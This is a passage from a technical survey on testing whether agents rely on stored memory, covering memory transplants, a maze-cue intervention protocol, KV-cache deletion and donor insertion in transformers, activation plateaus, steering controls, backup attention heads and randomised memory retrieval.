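The card-counting task allows a more precise prediction. Suppose the agent has counted 14 cards of one category and receives a summary from a donor game in which the count was 18. If two more cards of that category appear, an agent that uses the summary should answer 20, while the correct answer is 16. Confusion alone would not make 20 especially likely. Wang and colleagues found that the agent's answers matched the counts implied by the donor summary until the summary was next rewritten, then moved partly back towards the agent's own count.

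The timing of the measurement matters too. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) describes robot policies that received either their own history again, as a control for the replacement procedure, or the history of an episode with the opposite target. The current input stayed the same. The robots' later behaviour moved towards the target in the history they received. In one task, every action measured at an early stage was ambiguous between the two targets, but 21 of 24 actions at a later stage matched the inserted history. An experimenter who measured only the early actions would have wrongly concluded that the memory had no effect.

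Transplanting memories in both directions helps show whether any transplant would push behaviour the same way. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) exchanged the memories and conversation histories of two language-model agents in a simulated social world, while each kept its assigned personality. One agent had been completely inactive on the world's platform in the control run, but with the other's memory it took 4 actions and had 6 different partners. The other agent, given the inactive agent's memory, took no actions in 24 hours. General disruption could explain an active agent becoming inactive, but it is a poor explanation for the reverse. The test covered only one pair of agents, and because it moved everything they remembered, it doesn't identify which memory mattered.

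### What a near-optimal agent has to remember

In some environments, one can prove that an agent's memory must hold a distinction before running any experiment. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider an agent that faces several versions of an environment and isn't told which one it is in. Suppose that two versions, $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$, lead the agent to the same observed state but require different actions there. For the maze, these could be episodes with a north cue and episodes with a south cue, and the shared state is the junction. The theorem gives a lower bound on how much the agent's memory $M$ must differ between the versions when it reaches that state:

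$$\text{TV}(M_\sigma, M_{\tilde\sigma}) \ge 1 - \eta_\sigma - \eta_{\tilde\sigma}, \qquad \eta = \frac{\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}}{\rho\,\gamma^{t}\,\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}}$$

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. In the formula for $\eta$, $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the largest gap, across all versions, between the best possible return and the agent's return. $\rho$ is a lower bound on the probability that any near-optimal policy reaches the shared state at step $t$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor on later rewards, and $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$ is the smallest advantage of a right action over any other.

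The proof has three steps:

1. Each wrong action at the shared state costs at least $\varepsilon_{\text{gap}}$. An agent that loses at most $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ overall can therefore choose wrongly there with probability at most $\eta$.
2. The agent must turn north with probability at least $1-\eta_\sigma$ in one version and at most $\eta_{\tilde\sigma}$ in the other.
3. The policy chooses its action from the memory and the goal alone, and the goal is the same in both versions. The memory must therefore differ by at least as much as these probabilities do.

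With the rewards of Bakker's T-maze, 4 and −0.1, the gap is 4.1 if the agent has to turn as soon as it reaches the junction. If the discount factor is 0.99, the agent always reaches the junction at step 50, and its loss is at most 0.25, then $\eta$ is about 0.10 and the distance must be at least 0.80. If the agent could instead wait one step for a reward of −0.1, waiting would be almost as good as turning correctly and the gap would shrink to 0.14. The theorem would then guarantee a difference only for agents whose loss is less than about 0.04.

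*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) derives a similar result for agents that do well on average over a range of prediction tasks. Such an agent can't treat two histories as the same if they require clearly different predictions.

The theorem by Yamin and colleagues applies to the memory as a whole, so it doesn't show which component holds the distinction. It also applies only when the agent reaches the same observed state in both versions, so it doesn't cover an agent that walks along a different wall after each cue and can observe that wall at the junction.

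Yamin and colleagues illustrated the result with a fork in a corridor where the controls for up and down were sometimes swapped. When an agent first reached the fork, a probe of its memory could not detect whether they were swapped, because the agent had no evidence yet. After the agent had tried one arm and returned, probes of the agents with memory were 97% to 100% accurate, while a probe of the memoryless agent stayed at 50%. Yamin and colleagues didn't intervene on the memory. The theorem also doesn't strictly cover these agents, because a near-optimal agent would have to choose correctly on its first arrival, which was impossible without information about the controls.

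### A protocol for the maze cue

Suppose an experimenter believes that a particular subspace of a maze agent's hidden state stores the cue. The following protocol tests whether the agent relies on it:

1. **Set the terms in advance.** Find the subspace using one set of episodes and test it on another. Choose the steps to test, the outcomes to record, and the smallest difference that would count as an effect, here 10 percentage points.
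2. **Choose recipients and donors.** Take 400 episodes that the agent solves, half with each cue. Assign each one a random donor with the same cue and another with the opposite cue, from mazes with the same corridor length and at the same step. *MMLA* (2026) adds that donors must be chosen without regard to how the recipients turn out, and must not contain information from them.
3. **Check that the cue is in the state.** Replace the whole hidden state with the opposite-cue donor's just before the junction. If the turn doesn't reverse, the agent isn't using a cue from its hidden state at that point, and testing the subspace there is useless.
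4. **Change only the subspace.** In separate runs of each episode, put back its own value, insert the same-cue donor's value, insert the opposite-cue donor's value, and apply random changes of the same size in other directions.
5. **Record more than success.** Note whether the agent turns in its original direction, turns in the opposite direction or does neither, along with the north and south scores. Report the two cues separately. An agent that always turns south when disturbed will seem to follow every south donor, but it will ignore every north donor.
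6. **Repeat the test halfway down the corridor.** The agent should keep walking normally and then turn in the donor's direction at the junction. If it turns in its original direction, the network may have restored the cue from elsewhere in the state.

These invented results for two agents illustrate how to read the outcome. Each cell gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent turned in its original direction, turned the opposite way, or did neither.

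| Value placed in the subspace | Agent that relies on it | Fragile agent |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 98, 2, 0 | 98, 2, 0 |
| Same-cue donor's | 96, 3, 1 | 60, 25, 15 |
| Opposite-cue donor's | 6, 92, 2 | 58, 27, 15 |
| Random change of the same size | 94, 4, 2 | 59, 26, 15 |

The opposite-cue donor lowers the fragile agent's success by 40 points, but the same-cue donor lowers it almost as much, so the drop is not strong evidence of reliance. A more useful test compares how often the agent turns in the opposite direction with each kind of donor. The difference is 89 points for the agent that relies on the subspace and 2 points for the fragile one.

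A small experiment can miss a real effect, so a small difference is not by itself evidence of no effect. Wang and colleagues treat two agents as equivalent only if the whole 95% confidence interval for their difference lies within a margin set in advance, and the same rule works here. With 400 episodes per condition, the fragile agent's interval runs from about −4 to 8 points, which is within the 10-point margin.

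Before rejecting reliance, the experimenter also has to rule out a redundant copy of the cue with one more transplant, which replaces everything except the subspace with the opposite-cue donor's state. If neither the subspace nor the remainder alone reverses the turn but the whole state does, the agent may hold a copy in each, and reliance on the subspace remains unresolved. Reliance is refuted, for this agent at the tested steps, if the remainder alone reverses the turn as often as the whole state does and the two kinds of donor value in the subspace have equivalent effects for both cues.

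## Applying the methods to transformers

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which may be pieces of text, patches of an image or an agent's observations and actions. It keeps a record of every token in every layer, whereas a recurrent network has to fit the past into one vector of fixed size. An agent built on a transformer carries this record from step to step as its internal state. Most methods for recurrent agents still apply, but some controls have to change.

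### A state that grows

For each new token, every layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It stores the key and the value for all later tokens to use. Engineers call this store the key-value cache, and its size grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, as *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) explains. To read from the cache, the layer compares the current query $q$ with every stored key $k_i$ and averages the values $v_i$ according to how well the keys match:

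$$a_i = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_i/\sqrt d}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}, \qquad o = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

The attention weights $a_i$ add up to 1, $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors, and $o$ is the output. A layer usually does several of these calculations in parallel, each in its own attention head.

*Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) treats the cache as a recurrent state of unlimited size. It also reports that limiting the cache by dropping entries gave results nearly as good as the full model's, in some cases with only an eighth of the cache.

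Information can also travel through the residual stream and through text the agent writes. The residual stream is a vector for the current token that each layer reads and adds to. It lasts for one step, so changing it can affect later steps only through the keys and values that the layers compute from it, or through the model's output. Many agents write notes or summaries, which return as tokens in later prompts and are the only information left if the agent restarts with an empty cache.

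A recurrent update may correct a disturbed unit at the next step, but an ordinary key-value cache never rewrites old entries, so a change to an entry lasts as long as the entry does. An experimenter can also target only the entries for one token, such as the cue in a maze. However, *Asymptotic Behavior of Transformers* (2026) points out that in a network with several layers, the keys and values for each token depend on the context before it. The entries for a later corridor cell can therefore also contain a copy of the cue.

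### Deleting an entry

Setting a hidden unit to zero leaves the other units alone until the next update. Deleting a cache entry immediately changes the weight of all the others, because the remaining weights must again add up to 1. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) gives a formula for the new output, from which the change follows:

$$o_{-i} - o = \frac{a_i}{1-a_i}\,(o - v_i)$$

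*PeekKV* (2026) proves that this kind of result is exact for one head at one step. The attention weight alone is a poor guide to the effect of deleting a token, because a token can receive most of the attention and still make no difference when deleted if its value equals the current output.

Suppose one attention head of a maze agent reads the cue at the junction. The cue token has an attention weight of 0.4 and a value of +1 for north. A corridor token that has copied the cue has the same weight and value. The other tokens share the remaining weight of 0.2 and have a value of 0, so the head's output is 0.8.

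| Intervention | Drop when applied to one of the two entries | Drop when applied to both |
|---|---|---|
| Set the value to zero | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Delete the entry | 0.13 | 0.80 |

Zeroing the values has an additive effect, whereas deleting entries produces a strong interaction because most of the attention weight taken from one copy goes to the other. A Shapley or Sobol' analysis based on deletion would show this interaction even though it comes from how attention weights are normalised. *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* (2026) draws the same distinction between scaling an entry's value after the weights are fixed and removing the entry before normalisation.

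Single deletions can therefore miss a memory stored in several places. *Pixel Decodability Is Not a Compression Signal* (2026) hides the cached entries for one small area of an image at a time and measures the drop in the log probability of the correct answer. It warns that the drop can understate an area's importance when other areas hold the same information.

### Choosing the factors

Suppose a model with 32 layers and 8 key-value heads per layer has read 2,000 tokens. Its cache holds 512,000 key-value pairs. The sampling design for Sobol' indices needs $N(k+2)$ runs for $k$ factors, or about 512 million if each pair is a separate factor and $N = 1{,}000$. Dividing the tokens into 10 spans and the layers into 4 blocks reduces this to 40 factors and 42,000 runs. Treating keys and values separately doubles the factors to 80 and takes 82,000 runs. A Morris screen of the 40 factors with ten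 trajectories takes only 410 runs.

Grouping tokens would be necessary even with unlimited compute. *ResKV* (2026) notes that many tokens that each receive little attention can together carry a substantial share of it. If 1,000 tokens each have a weight of 0.0003, deleting any one of them has almost no effect, but together they account for 30% of the attention.

In a maze, the natural spans are the cue, the corridor and the junction. Layers and heads are also convenient groups. However, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks do not divide naturally into such parts, since single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things. An experimenter who has a hypothesis about the content can instead use a direction within a span's cached values.

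Swapping spans between two episodes also requires the tokens to line up. *Exact Finite Attention Responses From RoPE Derivatives* (2026) describes a design with eight candidate spans per prompt. The researchers checked that paired prompts had the same length, aligned spans and identical tokens outside those spans. They then replaced each span's keys, values or both, and started every run from a fresh copy of the original cache so that one change could not affect the next.

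The result also depends on when the experimenter swaps the cue's entries. If the swap happens just before the junction, the corridor entries still hold whatever they copied from the original cue, so the test measures how much the agent reads from the cue's own entries. If the swap happens at the start and the model recomputes the corridor, the copies change too, so the test measures the cue's total influence. A large difference between the two results is evidence that the agent reads copies.

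Some methods estimate interactions among many more factors than a full Shapley analysis can handle. *SPEX* (2025) treats the model's output as a function of which inputs are present and writes it as a sum of Fourier terms, one for each possible combination of inputs. If only a few terms are large, the algorithm can find them by running the model on a small fraction of the combinations. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reports that SPEX works with about 1,000 inputs, which form 499,500 pairs.

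The Fourier form is also more robust to noise. Computing an interaction among five inputs directly requires adding and subtracting 32 measurements, and their errors accumulate. A Fourier term averages over measurements, so the errors tend to cancel. The saving depends on having few large terms, and a memory spread thinly over hundreds of tokens may not meet that condition.

### Inserting another episode's content

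Replacing cached content with a donor's keeps the number of entries the same and can show whether the output follows the inserted content. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) inserted a state representing a different number into one layer of a language model, just before the model wrote a two-digit answer. The experiment supplied the same first digit in all conditions and made no further change, so the edit could affect the second digit only through the cache. The probability of the inserted number's second digit rose to 0.737, whereas inserting an unrelated number with the same first digit raised that probability only to 0.020. Both edits disturbed the model at the same place and moment, so general sensitivity cannot explain the difference.

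*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) provides more mixed evidence. It studies models that are given a row of meaningless filler tokens, such as dots, before they answer an addition question. For 500 pairs of questions with different answers, the researchers moved the donor's cached keys and values into the target run only at the filler positions. With 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers. The model's answer changed in 34.7% of cases and became the donor's in 6.4%, about a fifth of the changed answers. The rise in rank is evidence that the filler positions carry specific content. However, most of the changed answers could result from a mismatch between the transplanted entries and the rest of the cache, so a donor with the same answer is as important here as in a recurrent agent.

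Keys and values also contribute differently. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) edited a language model's state before it chose a number. Swapping the cached entries that the edit had altered in layers 30 to 35 reproduced the opposite continuation exactly. Swapping only the values produced about 54% of the movement, and swapping only the keys produced about 14%. These add up to 68%, so if the percentages are on the same scale as the full swap, about a third of the effect required both. An experimenter who swaps only values could therefore underestimate reliance on a memory.

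Swapping the entire cache is simpler but gives less information about what the model used. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) studies language models that pass their caches to one another. In its test, each receiving model gets the cache from a different example. That cache covers the sender's instructions, the input text and the positions where the sender computed without writing text. The test measures how much having the right cache helps, but it cannot show whether the benefit comes from the unwritten computation. The next step would be to swap each group of positions separately.

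### Activation plateaus and sensitive directions

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (July 2024), Stefan Heimersheim reported that the normal activations of GPT-2 small are surrounded by plateaus, regions in which a disturbance hardly changes the output. He rotated the residual stream at the last token of short texts while keeping its length constant. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When he started from randomly generated activations instead, the predictions changed as soon as the rotation began.

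Heimersheim also reported that rotating towards another real activation left the plateau sooner than rotating towards a random one. This result hasn't held up well, because Daniel Lee found a flaw in the baseline in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (September 2024). Heimersheim had computed each direction as the target activation minus the original one, so moving along it adds part of the target but also removes part of the original.

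Lee used the difference between two unrelated activations instead, and tested it on about two million tokens:

| Direction | How to compute it | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | Every direction equally likely | Smallest |
| Old baseline | Random activation minus the original | Larger than the new baseline |
| New baseline | One random activation minus another | Between the two |
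| Real activations | One real activation minus another | Close to the new baseline |

The random activations in the two baselines matched real ones in mean and covariance. When the original activation was excluded from the calculation, real and random directions differed little, and Heimersheim added a note to his post saying he was less confident in the earlier result.

Whether a component appears special can depend on the baseline. Lee also tested directions from sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. All of these directions had more effect than uniformly random ones. Against the new baseline, the result depended on the type of autoencoder and how many features it used at once.

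Later work has examined where the plateaus come from. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found that the output is highly sensitive at the boundaries of flat regions, and that these regions become more distinct with training and model size. *Activation Plateaus* (2025) gradually changed GPT-2 Large's activation from one prompt's to another's, for pairs of prompts that differed only in the last token. In some pairs, the output stayed close to the first prompt's, then switched abruptly to the second's. Freezing the outputs of the feedforward blocks removed the plateaus, while freezing those of the attention blocks had little effect.

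When a transformer's state is near a boundary, small disturbances in many directions may change the output, as in an undecided recurrent agent. An effect may then reflect general sensitivity rather than specific reliance. In the middle of a plateau, a small perturbation can miss a component that the model relies on, much as a derivative misses a stored bit. Testing several sizes of perturbation guards against both errors.

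*Finding features in transformers* (2026) found support for a better-controlled version of the original hypothesis. It computed directions from matched prompts that differed in one concept, such as English and Mandarin versions of the same text. In three models, perturbations along these directions left the plateau at much smaller sizes than perturbations along random or autoencoder directions.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, then asked whether such directions are more sensitive than mixtures of them. They modelled the response to a perturbation $\mathbf v$ as an increasing function of

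$$\sum_i w_i\,|\hat{\mathbf f}_i\cdot \mathbf v|^{\,p}$$

where $\hat{\mathbf f}_i$ are the directions and $w_i$ their sensitivities. If $p = 2$ and two directions are equally sensitive, a mixture of them has the same effect as a perturbation of equal size along either one. If $p$ is greater than 2, the mixture has less effect. As a control, they averaged the differences between 30 pairs of unrelated prompts. This gives a direction with the same statistical make-up as a concept direction, but without the concept.

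In the post version of *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, the mean exponent in Gemma-2-9B was 2.42 for the concept directions and 2.05 for this control. These figures imply that an even mixture of two concept directions has to be only about 6% larger than a perturbation along one of them to leave the plateau, compared with about 1% for the control directions. Sensitivity varied far more between individual directions, by a factor of up to about 70 on one measure. As with the Sokoban agent, an average over a few random controls would therefore be a poor estimate of general sensitivity.

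### When random directions steer

Researchers steer a language model by adding a vector to its activations that is intended to produce a particular behaviour. They can test whether the vector's direction matters by comparing the results with those from random vectors of the same length. In *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026), vectors for the language of the question gave a score of 65.87 on a multilingual mathematics test, compared with 62.43 for random vectors. The language vectors did better in 10 of 12 languages, but their direction accounted for only 3.4 points.

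Random vectors can also change the behaviour under study. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that random vectors made some larger Qwen models drift towards English, though less effectively than vectors computed for that purpose. It recommends judging a direction relative to the model's background sensitivity, as subtracting $G(t)$ does.

The strength of the steering can carry information, as well as its direction. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) adjusts the strength to the context, and found that random directions and even single neurons were then competitive with purpose-built directions on 6 of 11 tasks. Success with an adjustable strength is therefore weak evidence that the direction represents anything. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) addresses part of this problem by using a random control vector with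 the same magnitude as the tested vector at every token position.

### Later components that compensate

When an experimenter removes one component of a transformer, later components often compensate within the same step. A well-known example is GPT-2 small's circuit for completing a sentence with the right name, in which three attention heads normally help to write the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one started at 2.57 and changed by only 0.28 when all three heads were removed. Removing them along with eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each head individually.

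The method finds backup heads by measuring each head's effect twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and ranking heads by how much the effect increases. Like a redundant copy of the maze cue, a backup head matters only once the main heads are gone. The increase equals the sum of all interactions between the head and the removed set. The method takes only 284 evaluations per prompt for the 141 candidate heads.

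A matched control ruled out general damage as the explanation. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the main heads in depth, damage to the task and change in the output. When they removed these sets, the method did no better than chance at finding the backups. It scored 0.40, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.94 when they removed the main heads.

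Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on after damage. They argue that many of these components oppose the main signal all the time, so removing the signal simply reduces their opposition. To test this, they varied the signal gradually. If a component has the value $x$ on one prompt and $x'$ on a matched prompt with the opposite answer, setting it to $v$ gives a dose of

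$$\lambda = \frac{x + x' - 2v}{x' - x}$$

The dose is 1 for the original value, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the opposite prompt's value. The cue unit holds 2 after a north cue and 4 after a south cue. In a north episode, replacing its value with the mean gives a dose of 0, but setting it to zero gives a dose of 3.

Ahmad and colleagues studied four language models as they judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect. As the dose to these neurons fell, the contributions of 68 of 81 later neurons and directions changed roughly linearly, whereas the contribution of a component that switched on only after serious damage would have stayed flat at first. Of the 68, 52 moved against the main signal. Lines fitted to the results at three doses predicted those at 0.5 and −0.5 with a median error of 9% of the range.

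This is good evidence for standing opposition in these components. But Ahmad and colleagues selected them because their weights favour words related to truth or falsity, so 68 of 81 isn't an estimate for the whole network. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also found a gradual response. As researchers removed ten heads from Pythia-410M one at a time, the backup response grew and another group of heads suppressed the answer less and less.

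Removing a single component measures the effect that remains after the rest of the network has responded. Freezing the later components at their original outputs measures the effect without this compensation. If removing a stored cue has a large effect when the later components are frozen and a small one when they can respond, the agent normally uses the cue but can manage without it.

### Recurrent language models

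Some language models trained at large scale have a recurrent state of fixed size. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025), in *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, tested three methods on two such families, Mamba and RWKV. Steering worked, though often with smaller effects than in transformers. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was 0.15 in a Mamba model and 0.2 in a comparable transformer. The tuned lens, which reads a provisional prediction from each layer, also worked, as did probes that recover the right answer from models trained to give false ones. Using the same simple classifier, these probes had an average score of 0.76 for Mamba and 0.69 for the transformer.

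Paulo and colleagues also steered the models by adding a vector to the recurrent state. Combining this with ordinary steering had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because ordinary steering already changes the state. They did not test methods for tracing circuits, so their results don't establish that the compensation tests transfer.

*WriteSAE* (2026) makes more targeted edits to the recurrent state of newer models. It computes a direction that should make a chosen word more likely and writes it into the state at three positions. Among words that the model initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, this raised the share that appeared in the text from 33.3% to 100%. The result shows that the state can control the output, but it doesn't show that the model normally stores words this way.

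### Adapting the test of a maze cue

The excess effect, the formulas for Sobol' and Shapley values, and the comparison between same-cue and opposite-cue donors apply directly to a transformer agent. Experiments still need to test several moments and record which way the agent turns as well as whether it succeeds. The controls change as follows.

| Part of the test | Control for a transformer |
|---|---|
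| Random disturbance | Use differences between unrelated real activations, at several sizes |
| Deleting the cue's entries | Delete irrelevant entries with the same total attention weight |
| Inserting a donor's entries | Match token positions, and run the test with and without recomputing later entries |
| Searching for a second copy | Include later tokens that may have copied the cue |
| Removing a head or layer | Repeat with later components frozen at their original outputs |

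Deleting an entry increases the attention on the remaining entries, so a control deletion should increase it by the same amount. This is difficult to match in every head at once, so replacing the cue's content is usually the cleaner test. An experimenter can also block access to an entry without changing the store. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) does this by preventing chosen outputs from attending to one token at selected layers, and separately gives the same outputs a donor's keys and values. In the maze, blocking the junction's access to the cue would show where the agent reads it, and substituting a donor's entries would show whether the turn follows their content.

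### Memories stored as text

Many language-model agents keep written memories in an external store. A retrieval program picks a few that seem relevant to the current question and adds them to the prompt. Comparing the agent's success with and without a memory in past records can give a misleading estimate of that memory's value, because the question influences both which memories the program retrieves and how likely the agent is to succeed.

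Suppose a memory raises success from 20% to 40% on hard questions and from 80% to 90% on easy ones. The program retrieves it for 80 of 100 hard questions and 20 of 100 easy ones. The agent succeeds on 50% of questions with the memory and 68% without it. The memory appears to hurt performance, although it helps with both kinds of question.

Comparing answers to the same question with and without a memory avoids this problem. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Srivastava, 2026) had a model answer each question without memory, with one candidate memory, and with an altered version of that memory. Over 87 questions, memories labelled useful raised the score by an average of 0.307 on a scale from 0 to 1, while irrelevant ones lowered it by 0.009. The irrelevant memories serve as matched controls and show that adding just any memory does not help. However,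 the method needs the right answer to compute the score and used the labels to filter out harmful memories, so these results don't show how well it would work without those answers and labels.

The altered version is a weaker control. Useful memories scored only 0.027 higher than their altered versions, so the alteration left most of the benefit intact. This suggests that the benefit doesn't depend on exact wording, but testing for reliance on a particular fact requires changing that fact in the memory.

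Removing a memory from the store can fail for a different reason. If the retrieval program never selects the memory, the prompt is the same with or without it, and the estimated effect is zero however useful the memory would have been. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, found that this happened to 54% of the memories required to answer questions in one benchmark and 67% in another. They therefore randomised the retrieval instead:

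1. Fill most of the places in the prompt with the memories the program ranks highest.
2. Reserve the rest for memories drawn at random from a chosen pool, so that each one appears equally often, or as nearly so as possible.
3. Subtract the average result without a memory from the average result with it.

Because chance determines which memories fill the reserved places, the difficulty of the question no longer biases the comparison. The estimates separated required from unneeded memories with a score of 0.66, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, compared with 0.54 when the researchers randomised the store. The two designs did equally well for memories that the program already retrieved at least 80% of the time.

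A score of 0.66 is still modest, partly because each memory appears only five or six times in 90 runs, with two reserved places and a pool of 32. If each answer were equally likely to be right or wrong, the standard error of a memory's estimated effect would be about 22 percentage points. The estimates also depend on the question. Behnam and Wang reached a score of 0.78 when they estimated effects for each question separately, but only 0.58 when they pooled questions in the same test.

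A memory can also have an effect only when other memories are present. In one benchmark, correctness stayed near 0.2 until the prompt contained every required memory, then jumped to 0.73. A memory inserted at random will often appear useless because the others it depends on are absent, just as the maze cue appears useless without the junction marker. To detect such memories, an experimenter has to insert them in combination.

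None of these scores measures whether the answer follows the memory's content. The harmful memories in Srivastava's study, many of which contradicted the right answer, lowered the score by only 0.033. The model may still have relied on them, because replacing one wrong answer with another may hardly change the score. Counting how often the model repeated the memories' false statements would be a better test of reliance.
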